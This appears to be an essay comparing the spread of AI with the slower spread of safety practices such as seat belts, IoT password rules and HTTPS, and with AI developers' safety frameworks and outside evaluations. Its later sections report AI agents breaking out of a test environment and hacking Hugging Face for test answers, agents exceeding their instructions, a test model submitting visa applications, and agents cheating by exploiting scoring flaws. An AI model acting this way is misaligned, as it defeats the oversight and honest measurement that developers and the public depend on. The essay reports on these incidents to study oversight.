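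Ramp's figure is biased in both directions. It is pushed up because Ramp's customers, as the company admits, are keener on technology than the average firm, and pushed down because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. Ramp also changed its method during 2026, so the monthly figures may not be strictly comparable. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp explains that it is switching from counting adopters to measuring spending because the share of firms using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". But its own index stood at 56 percent in July and 55.9 percent in September, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that adoption slowed in August.

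McKinsey's respondents mostly work for organisations much larger than the typical firm, and more than a third work for ones with over $1 billion in revenue. A company of 50,000 people counts as an adopter if one marketing team uses a chatbot every week. The McKinsey figure is best read as the chance that at least one person in a large organisation uses AI regularly.

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than 25 percent within six months, but it grew by 14 percent, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by the technology news site TechInformed. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were. Forecasts of 50 billion connected devices were less accurate, but the forecasters were looking ten years ahead and had products to sell.

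### How much of the work AI does

Firms counted as adopters differ widely in how much they use AI. Among firms that pay for AI through Ramp, the median spends $12 per employee a month, less than the price of one $20 subscription. The median among the top 1 percent spends $7,401, according to TechInformed, or about $89,000 a year per employee, which is more than a typical American salary. In Britain, the average adopter uses 1.6 AI technologies, up from 1.4, and CMS reports that only a tenth use AI extensively.

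The share of work hours in which people use AI is the most direct measure of how deeply it has been adopted. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that American workers used generative AI for 5.7 percent of all work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1 percent in November 2024. By August 2025 more than a third of workers used it, so the average user spent well under one workday a week with it.

The growth came mostly from new users. In November 2025, 12 percent of workers had used generative AI every working day of the previous week. That share was up 32 percent from a year earlier, and the share using it at all was up 31 percent, so about three in ten users still used it daily. Executives use it lightly too. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 35 percent used AI for up to an hour a week and 29 percent for between one and five hours.

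Records from AI companies give a different picture. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to large organisations. Total output tokens, the fragments of words that a model generates, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had the product in June, they grew about fourfold. If the starting total is 1, these firms added about 3 of the 6 units of growth, or half.

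Tokens are a poor measure of work, because a model can produce more of them by writing longer answers that are no more useful. Chatterji and colleagues also found that use sped up in early 2026 among all customers at once, whether they had signed up recently or two years before. If firms had been gradually learning to use the tool, those that started earlier should have sped up earlier. The timing suggests a cause that reached every customer together, such as a better model or a new feature.

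Engineers and technical staff make up about 11 percent of the tool's weekly users at the average organisation in the study, and executives, founders and partners 9 percent, so use is not confined to programmers. Trainees and workers early in their careers send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm. More than half of users write documents with the tool in a given week, and nearly half do technical work on a computer. Chatterji and colleagues all worked for OpenAI as staff or contractors, and they had job titles for only some users.

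The median public company that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median public company that did not. Buyers had also spent more per employee in earlier years on research and on running the organisation. This fits the theory that a general-purpose technology needs complements within the firm, though the link with organisational spending weakens when technology companies and others with heavy research budgets are excluded. Large firms were more likely to buy the product but used it less per employee.

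Hours of use will become a worse measure as firms hand whole tasks to agents. An employee who spends ten minutes setting an agent to work overnight records ten minutes of use. In McKinsey's poll, 40 percent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

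### Profits and productivity

In Tinkoff and colleagues' results, 80 percent of respondents who use AI at work reported higher personal productivity. Only 37 percent said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, although the share of adopters scaling it up had risen from 38 to 44 percent. About 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of profit and called its effect significant, and that share did not grow either.

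Managers describe the same gap. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes a dinner of personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Brian Elliott, who advises employers on workplace change, told Peck that AI has made writing code faster without speeding up decisions about what to do with it, which is also Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about software engineers.

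Payment records are more encouraging, but they don't establish whether AI spending raises revenue. The top quarter of AI spenders in Ramp's data more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while firms that spent nothing on AI grew by 15 percent. The two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT. But a firm that starts growing quickly for any reason buys more software, so revenue growth may be driving AI spending as much as the reverse.

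National statistics show no clear productivity gain from AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. That month, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of a gain from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

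A gain of the size that the worker surveys imply would be hard to see. If AI assists 5.7 percent of hours and raises output in each by 25 percent, the figure implied by the earliest estimates, then

0.057 × 0.25 ≈ 1.4 percent

Over the nearly three years between ChatGPT's release and August 2025, that is about half a percentage point a year, and the series often moves by more than that for other reasons. The productivity J-curve could also hide some of it, because firms redesigning their work record the costs before the benefits. The official figures are therefore enough to rule out a large jump in productivity, but not to tell a modest gain from none.

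### From code to clinics

AI has spread most where the work is already on a screen. In March 2026, the share of firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI was 77 percent in technology, 68 percent in finance, 52 percent in manufacturing, 36 percent in health care, 35 percent in construction and 28 percent in hotels and restaurants. The Census Bureau's figures are much lower but follow a similar order, with 39.7 percent in information, 33.9 percent in finance and about 14 percent in retail.

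AI adoption is furthest ahead in programming. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in August 2025, though those occupations account for only 3 or 4 percent of American jobs. GitHub began selling Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant, in 2022. By mid-2026, about a fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations were scaling up coding agents, and 32 percent said they had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it themselves with such tools.

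Programmers already had most of the complements. Their work is text in a shared repository that an AI system can read, and automatic tests catch many of the mistakes. In other fields, the knowledge a model needs is often scattered among old databases, emails and people's memories. Appel and colleagues found that firms may have to make costly investments in data and organisation to gather this knowledge before they can use AI for complex work.

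The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contrasts coding tools with medical ones. Coding tools spread within a few years, while medical tools have to wait for approval and for staff to learn to use them. The delay applies mainly to tools that diagnose or treat patients. A program that turns a doctor's dictation into notes needs no such approval, which helps explain why most American doctors use AI but few rely on it for diagnosis.

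Finance shows both patterns. In November 2025, 63 percent of its workers used generative AI, the highest share among the large industries Allen compared. Yet banks are holding back from bigger changes because they fear hackers and worry they would be liable if an agent spent a customer's money without permission. Rob Hornby, joint chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who thinks they might be liable "is just stopping the activity". A bank clerk can ask a chatbot to summarise a document without risking an unauthorised payment.

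### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a case where the technology works but mistakes can kill. In March 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles on a course of about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and in November 2007 six finished a course through mock city streets with other moving cars. Google hired several engineers from these races and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo.

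Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, 15 years after the first vehicles finished the desert race. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than half a million in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Americans make several hundred million car trips a day, so Waymo provides roughly one in ten thousand. If driverless cars eventually take over most driving, their start lag is already more than twenty years and still growing.

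Waymo calculated that its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. California still barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

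The episode fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which safety limits how fast AI is deployed. Other AI products may not take as long, though. Waymo's rides rose tenfold in two and a half years, so a product can spread quickly once it is good enough and regulators allow it.

### Which predictions the figures bear out

Scott Alexander's claim that people would not wait for their institutions has held up well. Workers adopted AI before their employers did, or at least before their employers reported it, and use spread fastest where they didn't need permission. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that generative AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer in hours of use, which Esposito and Zhang's measure does not cover. The same claim about the number of users would be wrong.

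Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far that use by individuals would not quickly change organisations. The best evidence for this is the stalled profit figures in McKinsey's poll, although they come from managers' impressions, not accounts. Managers have also overestimated how soon AI would cut jobs. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only about half as many said it had.

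Use rose at the same time among OpenAI's customers, which supports the opposing view that better models and products can deepen use quickly, even in firms that have not reorganised. The evidence covers only nine months and one company's product, and similar records from other suppliers would make it more convincing.

These figures are not yet enough to distinguish a ten-year spread from a forty-year one. Esposito and Zhang modeled how different speeds of adoption would affect employment data. If AI's efficiency gains had reached every firm at once, hours of paid work would have fallen by 4.6 percent almost immediately, and the data rule that out. If the gains spread over seven years, hours would fall at most 0.23 percent below their usual path, which payroll statistics could not distinguish from no effect at all.

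The surveys also can't test the most extreme claim made by people who expect AI to spread quickly, that AI developers will speed up their own research long before anyone else catches up. The Census Bureau's survey would count Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the new code, as one adopter, the same as a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus.

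## Why safety practices spread more slowly than products

Workers took up chatbots before their employers did because a chatbot helps on the day they first use it. A safety practice is a routine that makes harm from a technology less likely or less severe, such as wearing a seat belt, installing a security update or testing a product before release. Safety practices usually bring no such immediate benefit, and some have taken decades to spread among people who already owned everything they needed to follow them.

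### Preventive innovations

Everett Rogers used the term "preventive innovation" for something people adopt now to avoid a harm that might come later. He argued in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002) that such innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. The chapter *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives low-salt diets, burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples, and notes that many other innovations offer an immediate gain.

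The reward for adopting a safety practice is also uncertain, and it is invisible when the practice works. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) describes the result of successful prevention as a "non-event". A household whose alarm deterred a burglar has the same experience as one that no burglar considered. Safety practices are therefore weak from the start on two of Rogers's five attributes, relative advantage and observability. Trials don't help much either, because a trial usually doesn't include the event the practice is meant to protect against, such as a car crash.

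Road deaths show how rarely a very good safety practice visibly pays off. In 1960, 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks, which covered 662 billion miles, according to Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. That is one death per 23.5 million miles. A modern belt cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by 45 percent, so the chance that it saves a life on a ten-mile trip would have been

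(10 / 23,500,000) × 0.45 ≈ 1 in 5.2 million

Over 50 years of 1,000 car trips a year, the chance that a seat belt saves your life is about 1 in 100, or slightly less, because some cars carried more than one person. At five seconds a trip, buckling up would take about 70 hours. If a fatal crash takes away 30 years of life, wearing the belt adds about 2,500 hours of life on average. That is well worth the time, but about 99 in 100 people who always buckle up will never have their life saved by it.

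Rogers's own historical example is less clear, because the benefit was easy to see. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by halfway through the voyage. The British Navy adopted citrus juice only in 1795, though it readily accepted new ships and guns in the meantime. Rogers blames the delay on competition from other remedies and the low standing of James Lind, the naval physician who repeated the experiment in 1747.

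Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or buying solar electricity. They expected people to be less willing to adopt something if its purpose was prevention, but the belief that solar power helps prevent climate change was the strongest predictor of intending to sign up. The respondents came through an electricity company's website and reported only their intentions, which committed them to nothing. The result suggests that people can like the idea of prevention, as American drivers did for years before they wore seat belts.

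### Seat belts

Volvo introduced the three-point belt, which crosses both lap and chest, in Sweden in 1959 and in the United States in 1963. American carmakers had offered lap belts as an option since 1956 and fitted them to the front seats of all new cars by about 1964. The federal government required belts in new cars from January 1968, basing its rule on the laws of 32 states, according to a letter from NHTSA's chief counsel, Dubbin (1996). At first most cars had a separate shoulder belt, and only 15 to 25 percent of people who fastened the lap belt also used the shoulder one. The government required three-point belts in the front seats of new cars from September 1973.

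New York was the first state to require people to wear them, in December 1984.

| Year | What had happened | Share wearing a belt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | Eight years of new cars with belts | 19% |
| 1982 | Fourteen years | 11% |
| 1984 | First state law in December | 14% |
| 1987 | Laws in 29 states | 42% |
| 1994 | Laws in nearly every state | 58% |
| 2005 | | 82% |
| 2016 | | 90% |
| 2025 | | 91% |

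The figures up to 1987 cover drivers in 19 cities, and the later ones come from a national sample that includes front-seat passengers, so the two series are only roughly comparable. The fall from 19 to 11 percent comes from a single survey, and it happened while people were scrapping the last cars without belts, so use fell even as more Americans had belts available. But Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection* puts use as fairly steady at about 14 percent from the early 1970s until the first laws.

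The government had already tried to force people to wear seat belts. From September 1973, new cars would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this, and after 14 months NHTSA replaced the requirement with a warning that lasted four to eight seconds.

New York's law worked much better. *Evaluation of New York State's Mandatory Occupant Restraint Law* (Rood, Kraichy and McCartt, 1987) reported that observed belt use in front seats rose from 16 percent in October 1984 to 57 percent the following April. By September it had slipped to 46 percent. There were about 30,000 convictions during the year, nearly all with fines of $25 or less, and drivers increasingly doubted that police were enforcing the law strictly. Even so, Rood and colleagues estimated that the law saved 220 lives in 1985.

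In interviews before the law took effect, nearly two thirds of drivers favoured it, although only about one in six people in front seats wore a belt at the time. These drivers evidently already thought belts were a good idea, but they needed a reason to wear one on an ordinary trip, such as a small fine they could get that day.

Britain followed a similar path. Carmakers there had to fit front seat belts from 1965, and after intensive advertising about 30 percent of drivers wore them by the early 1970s, according to *Paternalism in Historical Context*. Parliament then rejected or dropped ten attempts at a law before wearing a belt became compulsory in 1983, 18 years after the fitting requirement. The gap in the United States was 17 years. Observed belt use in Britain has since often exceeded 90 percent, but it is below 40 percent in some places with similar laws.

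American seat belt laws explain the jump in belt use in the mid-1980s better than the rise since then. Use has more than doubled since 1987. Kahane credits national campaigns combined with enforcement, and stronger "primary" laws that let police stop a car solely because someone in it is unbelted. The difference between states with strong and weak laws is now small. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) reports 91.9 percent use in states with primary laws and 88.7 percent in the others. Most drivers have now grown up with belts, so habit probably accounts for much of the use that once depended on fines.

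The last people to adopt the practice are those who need it most. In 2024, 8.8 percent of people in front seats were not wearing belts, but they made up 39.7 percent of those who died in front seats in the daytime. Their risk of death relative to everybody else's was

(39.7 / 8.8) ÷ (60.3 / 91.2) ≈ 6.8

If a seat belt prevents 45 percent of deaths, not wearing one raises the death rate by a factor of only 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8. The remaining difference between people who don't wear belts and people who do, a factor of almost four, means that those who don't also have more crashes or worse ones. So 91 percent adoption prevents much less than 91 percent of the avoidable deaths.

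The first federal rule requiring seat belts in cars came nine years after the three-point belt was introduced. The first law requiring people to wear them came 17 years after that, and belt use took about 31 more years to reach 90 percent. Almost every American household had a car for most of those 57 years.

### When the harm falls on somebody else

Seat belts ought to be an easy case, because they protect the person who makes the effort to wear them. Effort put into computer security often protects someone else. In 2001 the security engineer Ross Anderson wrote that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computers, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals using those computers to attack a large company. He argued that much poor security comes from such incentives and not from a lack of technical solutions.

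A company that sells devices will pay for a fix, if it cares only about money, when

cost of the fix < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the loss × share of the loss the company bears

Suppose a firm sells 100,000 cameras and could secure them for $1 each, or $100,000 in total. Criminals might use the cameras in an attack that costs its victims $5 million, and the fix lowers the chance of this by 10 percentage points. The fix is therefore worth $500,000 to society, five times its cost. But if the firm would bear only 2 percent of the loss, through complaints and bad publicity, the fix is worth $10,000 to the firm, so the firm will not pay for it. A law or a court would have to make the firm bear at least 20 percent of the loss for the fix to be worth paying for.

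A shopper cannot tell a secure camera from an insecure one by looking, and the owner of a hijacked camera may notice nothing because it still works. This makes it hard for customers to reward better security by paying more, so firms that spend money on security lose sales to cheaper rivals that don't.

### Shared passwords and the Mirai attack

For years many makers of cameras, video recorders and routers shipped every unit of a model with the same user name and password, which anyone could look up in the manual. Most owners never changed them, and some devices gave them no way to. Manufacturers can easily fix this by printing a different password on each unit or by locking the device until its owner chooses one.

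People in the field knew about the weakness long before it caused a disaster. Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University scanned large parts of the internet and reported in December 2010 that more than 540,000 devices still accepted their factory passwords. In 2012 an anonymous researcher illegally took control of about 420,000 such devices and used them to map the internet.

Mirai, a malicious program that appeared in August 2016, exploited the same weakness. It searched the internet for devices that accepted remote logins and tried a list of about 60 common factory user names and passwords. Each device it took over joined the search. At its peak Mirai controlled about 600,000 devices, which its operators could order to flood a target with traffic. On 21 October an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other services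 hard to reach for hours in parts of the United States and Europe.

Gartner estimated that 6.4 billion connected devices were in use in 2016, so the Mirai botnet at its peak had infected about one in 10,000 of them. A minority of drivers don't wear seat belts, but they mainly endanger themselves. The owners of the cameras Mirai infected lost almost nothing, while Dyn, the internet company it attacked, and Dyn's customers paid for the damage.

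### From a voluntary code to legal duties

In October 2018 the British government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for makers of consumer devices. The first three were to stop using shared default passwords, give people a public way to report security flaws, and keep software up to date. The code was voluntary, and two companies, HP and the smart home firm Centrica Hive, signed up at its launch. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the guidelines into a technical specification in 2019. In June 2020 it published them as a full European standard, EN 303 645, which was also voluntary.

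California's law came first, taking effect in January 2020. It requires any connected device that people can log in to from outside the home to have either a unique password or a step that makes the owner set a new one. Britain's law took effect on 29 April 2024. It bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates, though that period can be very short. Companies that break the British law can be fined up to £10 million or 4 percent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

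In the European Union, wireless devices that connect to the internet have had to meet security requirements since August 2025 under an older law on radio equipment. The broader Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers almost all hardware and software that can connect to a network, but its major duties apply later. The first begins on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers must start reporting flaws that attackers are already exploiting, within 24 hours of learning of them. The main duties, which include secure default settings and security updates, normally for at least five years, apply from 11 December 2027.

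| Legal duty | Date it applies | Years after the 2010 scan | Years after the attack on Dyn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's password law | January 2020 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| British law | April 2024 | 13.4 | 7.5 |
| EU rules for radio equipment | August 2025 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 2027 | 17.0 | 11.1 |

Counting from 2010 understates the legislators' delay, since security specialists had warned about default passwords long before anyone measured how common they were. The lags are still shorter than the one for seat belts, where the first law on use came 25 years after the three-point belt. Mirai probably helped by disrupting Twitter, which made the risk visible to the public.

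The United States chose a voluntary label instead of a national law. The Federal Communications Commission approved the Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024, and the White House launched it in January 2025. Manufacturers could submit products for testing and put a shield logo on those that passed, so that shoppers could see which devices were secure. The commission then began investigating the Chinese connections of UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen to run the scheme. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any product had carried the label. An executive order in June 2025 had already directed federal agencies to prepare to require the mark on the consumer devices they buy, starting in January 2027. That requirement would give manufacturers a reason to take part that shoppers have so far not provided.

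Data on compliance are thin. The best series covers the second guideline of the British code, which calls for a way to report security flaws, because anyone can check a company's website for one. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that fewer than 10 percent of the device makers it examined offered one in 2018, 27 percent in 2022 and just over a third in 2024. So six years after the code, and in the year the British law took effect, most manufacturers still had no reporting channel, which needs little more than a web page and somebody to read the messages. The count covers companies around the world, including some that don't sell in Britain, so it understates compliance among those the law covers.

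Passwords are hard to check because a tester has to buy each device and set it up. Rules against shared passwords also apply only to new sales. A camera from 2015 with a shared password remains legal to use for as long as it works, much as cars without seat belts stayed on American roads for years after belts became mandatory in new cars in 1968.

### Encrypted web traffic

Websites adopted one safety practice, HTTPS, much faster once a few companies insisted on it. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so nobody on the network between them can read or alter it. Netscape, then the leading browser maker, introduced it in the mid-1990s. For the next twenty years it mostly protected payments and passwords. Site owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and renew it regularly, and the benefit went to visitors who could hardly tell the difference.

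The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2015 to 58 percent in June 2017 and 81 percent in February 2020. Seat belt use in the United States took 18 years to rise by a similar amount, from 42 percent in 1987 to 82 percent in 2005.

Two changes close together encouraged websites to adopt encryption. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit backed by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, and others, began issuing free certificates, which its software could install and renew automatically. Browser makers meanwhile began warning visitors about unencrypted pages. From January 2017, Google's Chrome showed "Not secure" beside the address of unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and from July 2018 it did so for all unencrypted pages. Google had also begun in 2014 to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results.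 Shops that had seen no advantage in encryption now risked losing customers immediately if they went without it.

The timing does not show which change mattered more. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about mass surveillance had already pushed some large sites to encrypt. Because the figures count page loads, a few popular sites can change them substantially. Hosting companies often switched on encryption for small sites, without the sites doing anything themselves.

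Browser makers and NHTSA both tried to impose a safety practice through the product, but only the browser makers succeeded. NHTSA's ignition rule required effort from every driver on every trip, while encryption required none from website visitors, and automatic certificates left site owners with one task or none. The few companies that make browsers could also reach nearly every website in the world, and they gained trust by looking after users' security.

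Connected devices also have gatekeepers, but weaker ones. The British law applies to importers and retailers as well as manufacturers, so a shop can be penalized for selling a camera with a shared password. Matter, the common standard for home devices, requires each device to carry its own digital certificate, and Amazon, Apple and Google can refuse to let devices without one join through Matter. A cheap camera ordered from an overseas seller and controlled through the maker's own app may not go through any of these checks.

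## How quickly AI safety practices are being adopted

A few browser makers got most websites to encrypt their traffic within a few years. Security in connected cameras depended on a great many manufacturers and improved much more slowly. AI has both a small group of adopters and a large one. A handful of companies develop the most capable models, and one agreement can cover them all. Many thousands of other firms, which European law calls deployers, use those models in their work, and each has to change its own routines.

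Developers have made safety promises quickly. The date they began keeping those promises is harder to establish, and they have since weakened some of them.

### Published safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's public account of which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Ten of them did, counting a draft from xAI. By December 2025, when METR updated its comparison of the frameworks, 12 companies had one.

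Most of the leading developers therefore took up the practice within 17 months, before any law required it. That is much faster than drivers took up seat belts, but AI also changes faster than cars do. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months, as METR estimated in March 2025, then over 17 months it grew by a factor of

2^(17/7) ≈ 5.4

A company can also change its framework after publishing it. Anthropic originally committed not to train more capable models until it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Counting published frameworks doesn't capture such changes.

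Safety frameworks give outsiders something to check a company against. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, but questioned whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. It could do so only because Anthropic had written the threshold down.

### Testing by outsiders before release

OpenAI has supported independent tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and that July seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release.

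METR has tested more models for dangerous abilities than most outside groups. The list of its work in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has 15 entries between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the only developers involved were OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. Government institutes and other groups have tested models from more companies.

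The dates on the list also show how early the public learned the results.

| Model | Release | METR's report | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 days |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |

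METR's reports on GPT-4.5 and o3 also came out the day each model was released. OpenAI therefore had to give testers models that were still changing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for deception and for the ability to plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks, among other things.

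None of these testers can stop a release. An American executive order of June 2026 gave national security agencies 30 days to review the models most capable of cyberattacks, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that developers take part voluntarily and the government cannot block a launch.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests before release come too late to catch problems with models that a developer is already using internally. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, whether or not the public would ever use them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

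In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise on 12 September. The two companies have carried out the promise very differently.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Its six members have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

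Some of this practice began before the promise. METR published its eleven-week assessment of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, so the work must have started by about 20 August. Anthropic removed much of the key evidence before publication, which showed a limit of the arrangement. In the February pilot, when METR had narrower access, it reported almost no removals that mattered to its conclusions. Broader access may let evaluators see more evidence that they cannot publish.

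OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each for a defined task (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November). Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what it could not see. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and cheating (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

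OpenAI went from Altman's promise of "employee level" access for evaluators to signed agreements in 65 days, which is very quick, but the agreements cover less than he promised. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

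### What incidents did to the pace

In April 2020, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors recommended work on outside audits of AI developers. More than six years passed before developers began treating outside evaluators almost as colleagues, and most of the change came in the few months after a series of public failures.

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. From late August, reports of agents exceeding their instructions appeared every week or two. In September came the pledges of access and the White House accord, in which AI companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In October Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

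*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's new AI task force took its first action because a model that Anthropic was testing had, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports of such incidents. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one official will build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early, and that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules.

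The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

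These commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators working, so the deadline will probably have more effect on Nvidia and on SpaceX, which now makes Grok. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models but are not among the six companies.

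The effect of the incidents is hard to separate from that of competition, since Altman made his pledge in response to Anthropic's. Still, the sequence resembles the history of device passwords, where legislators acted only after the attack on Dyn. The AI companies responded within weeks, compared with years for the password laws.

### A fall in transparency

Another measure of progress is how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they describe their training data or the risks of their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

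Most of the first year's gain had therefore been lost, but the scores are not strictly comparable. The researchers redesigned the indicators in early 2025, and fewer companies prepared their own reports. In 2024 all 14 developers had supplied reports, often including information they had never published before. For the next index, the researchers contacted 23 companies, but only seven prepared their own reports and the team wrote six more itself, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). An outside team will find fewer answers, so some of the fall in scores comes from companies declining to take part. Declining also reduces transparency, but it is different from publishing less.

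IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Without it the average of the other twelve companies is

(13 × 40.69 − 95) / 12 ≈ 36

which is about where the index started. Some large developers fell a long way, including Meta, from 60 to 31.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the original index, found that the ten companies met 62 percent of the indicators about what their models could do, but only 24 percent of those about risks and 26 percent of those about measures to reduce them. Customers want to know what a model can do before they buy it, so a developer gains immediately from publishing its abilities. It gains much less from publishing its dangers, which fits Rogers's account of preventive innovations.

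### Models that cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios that it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
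| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
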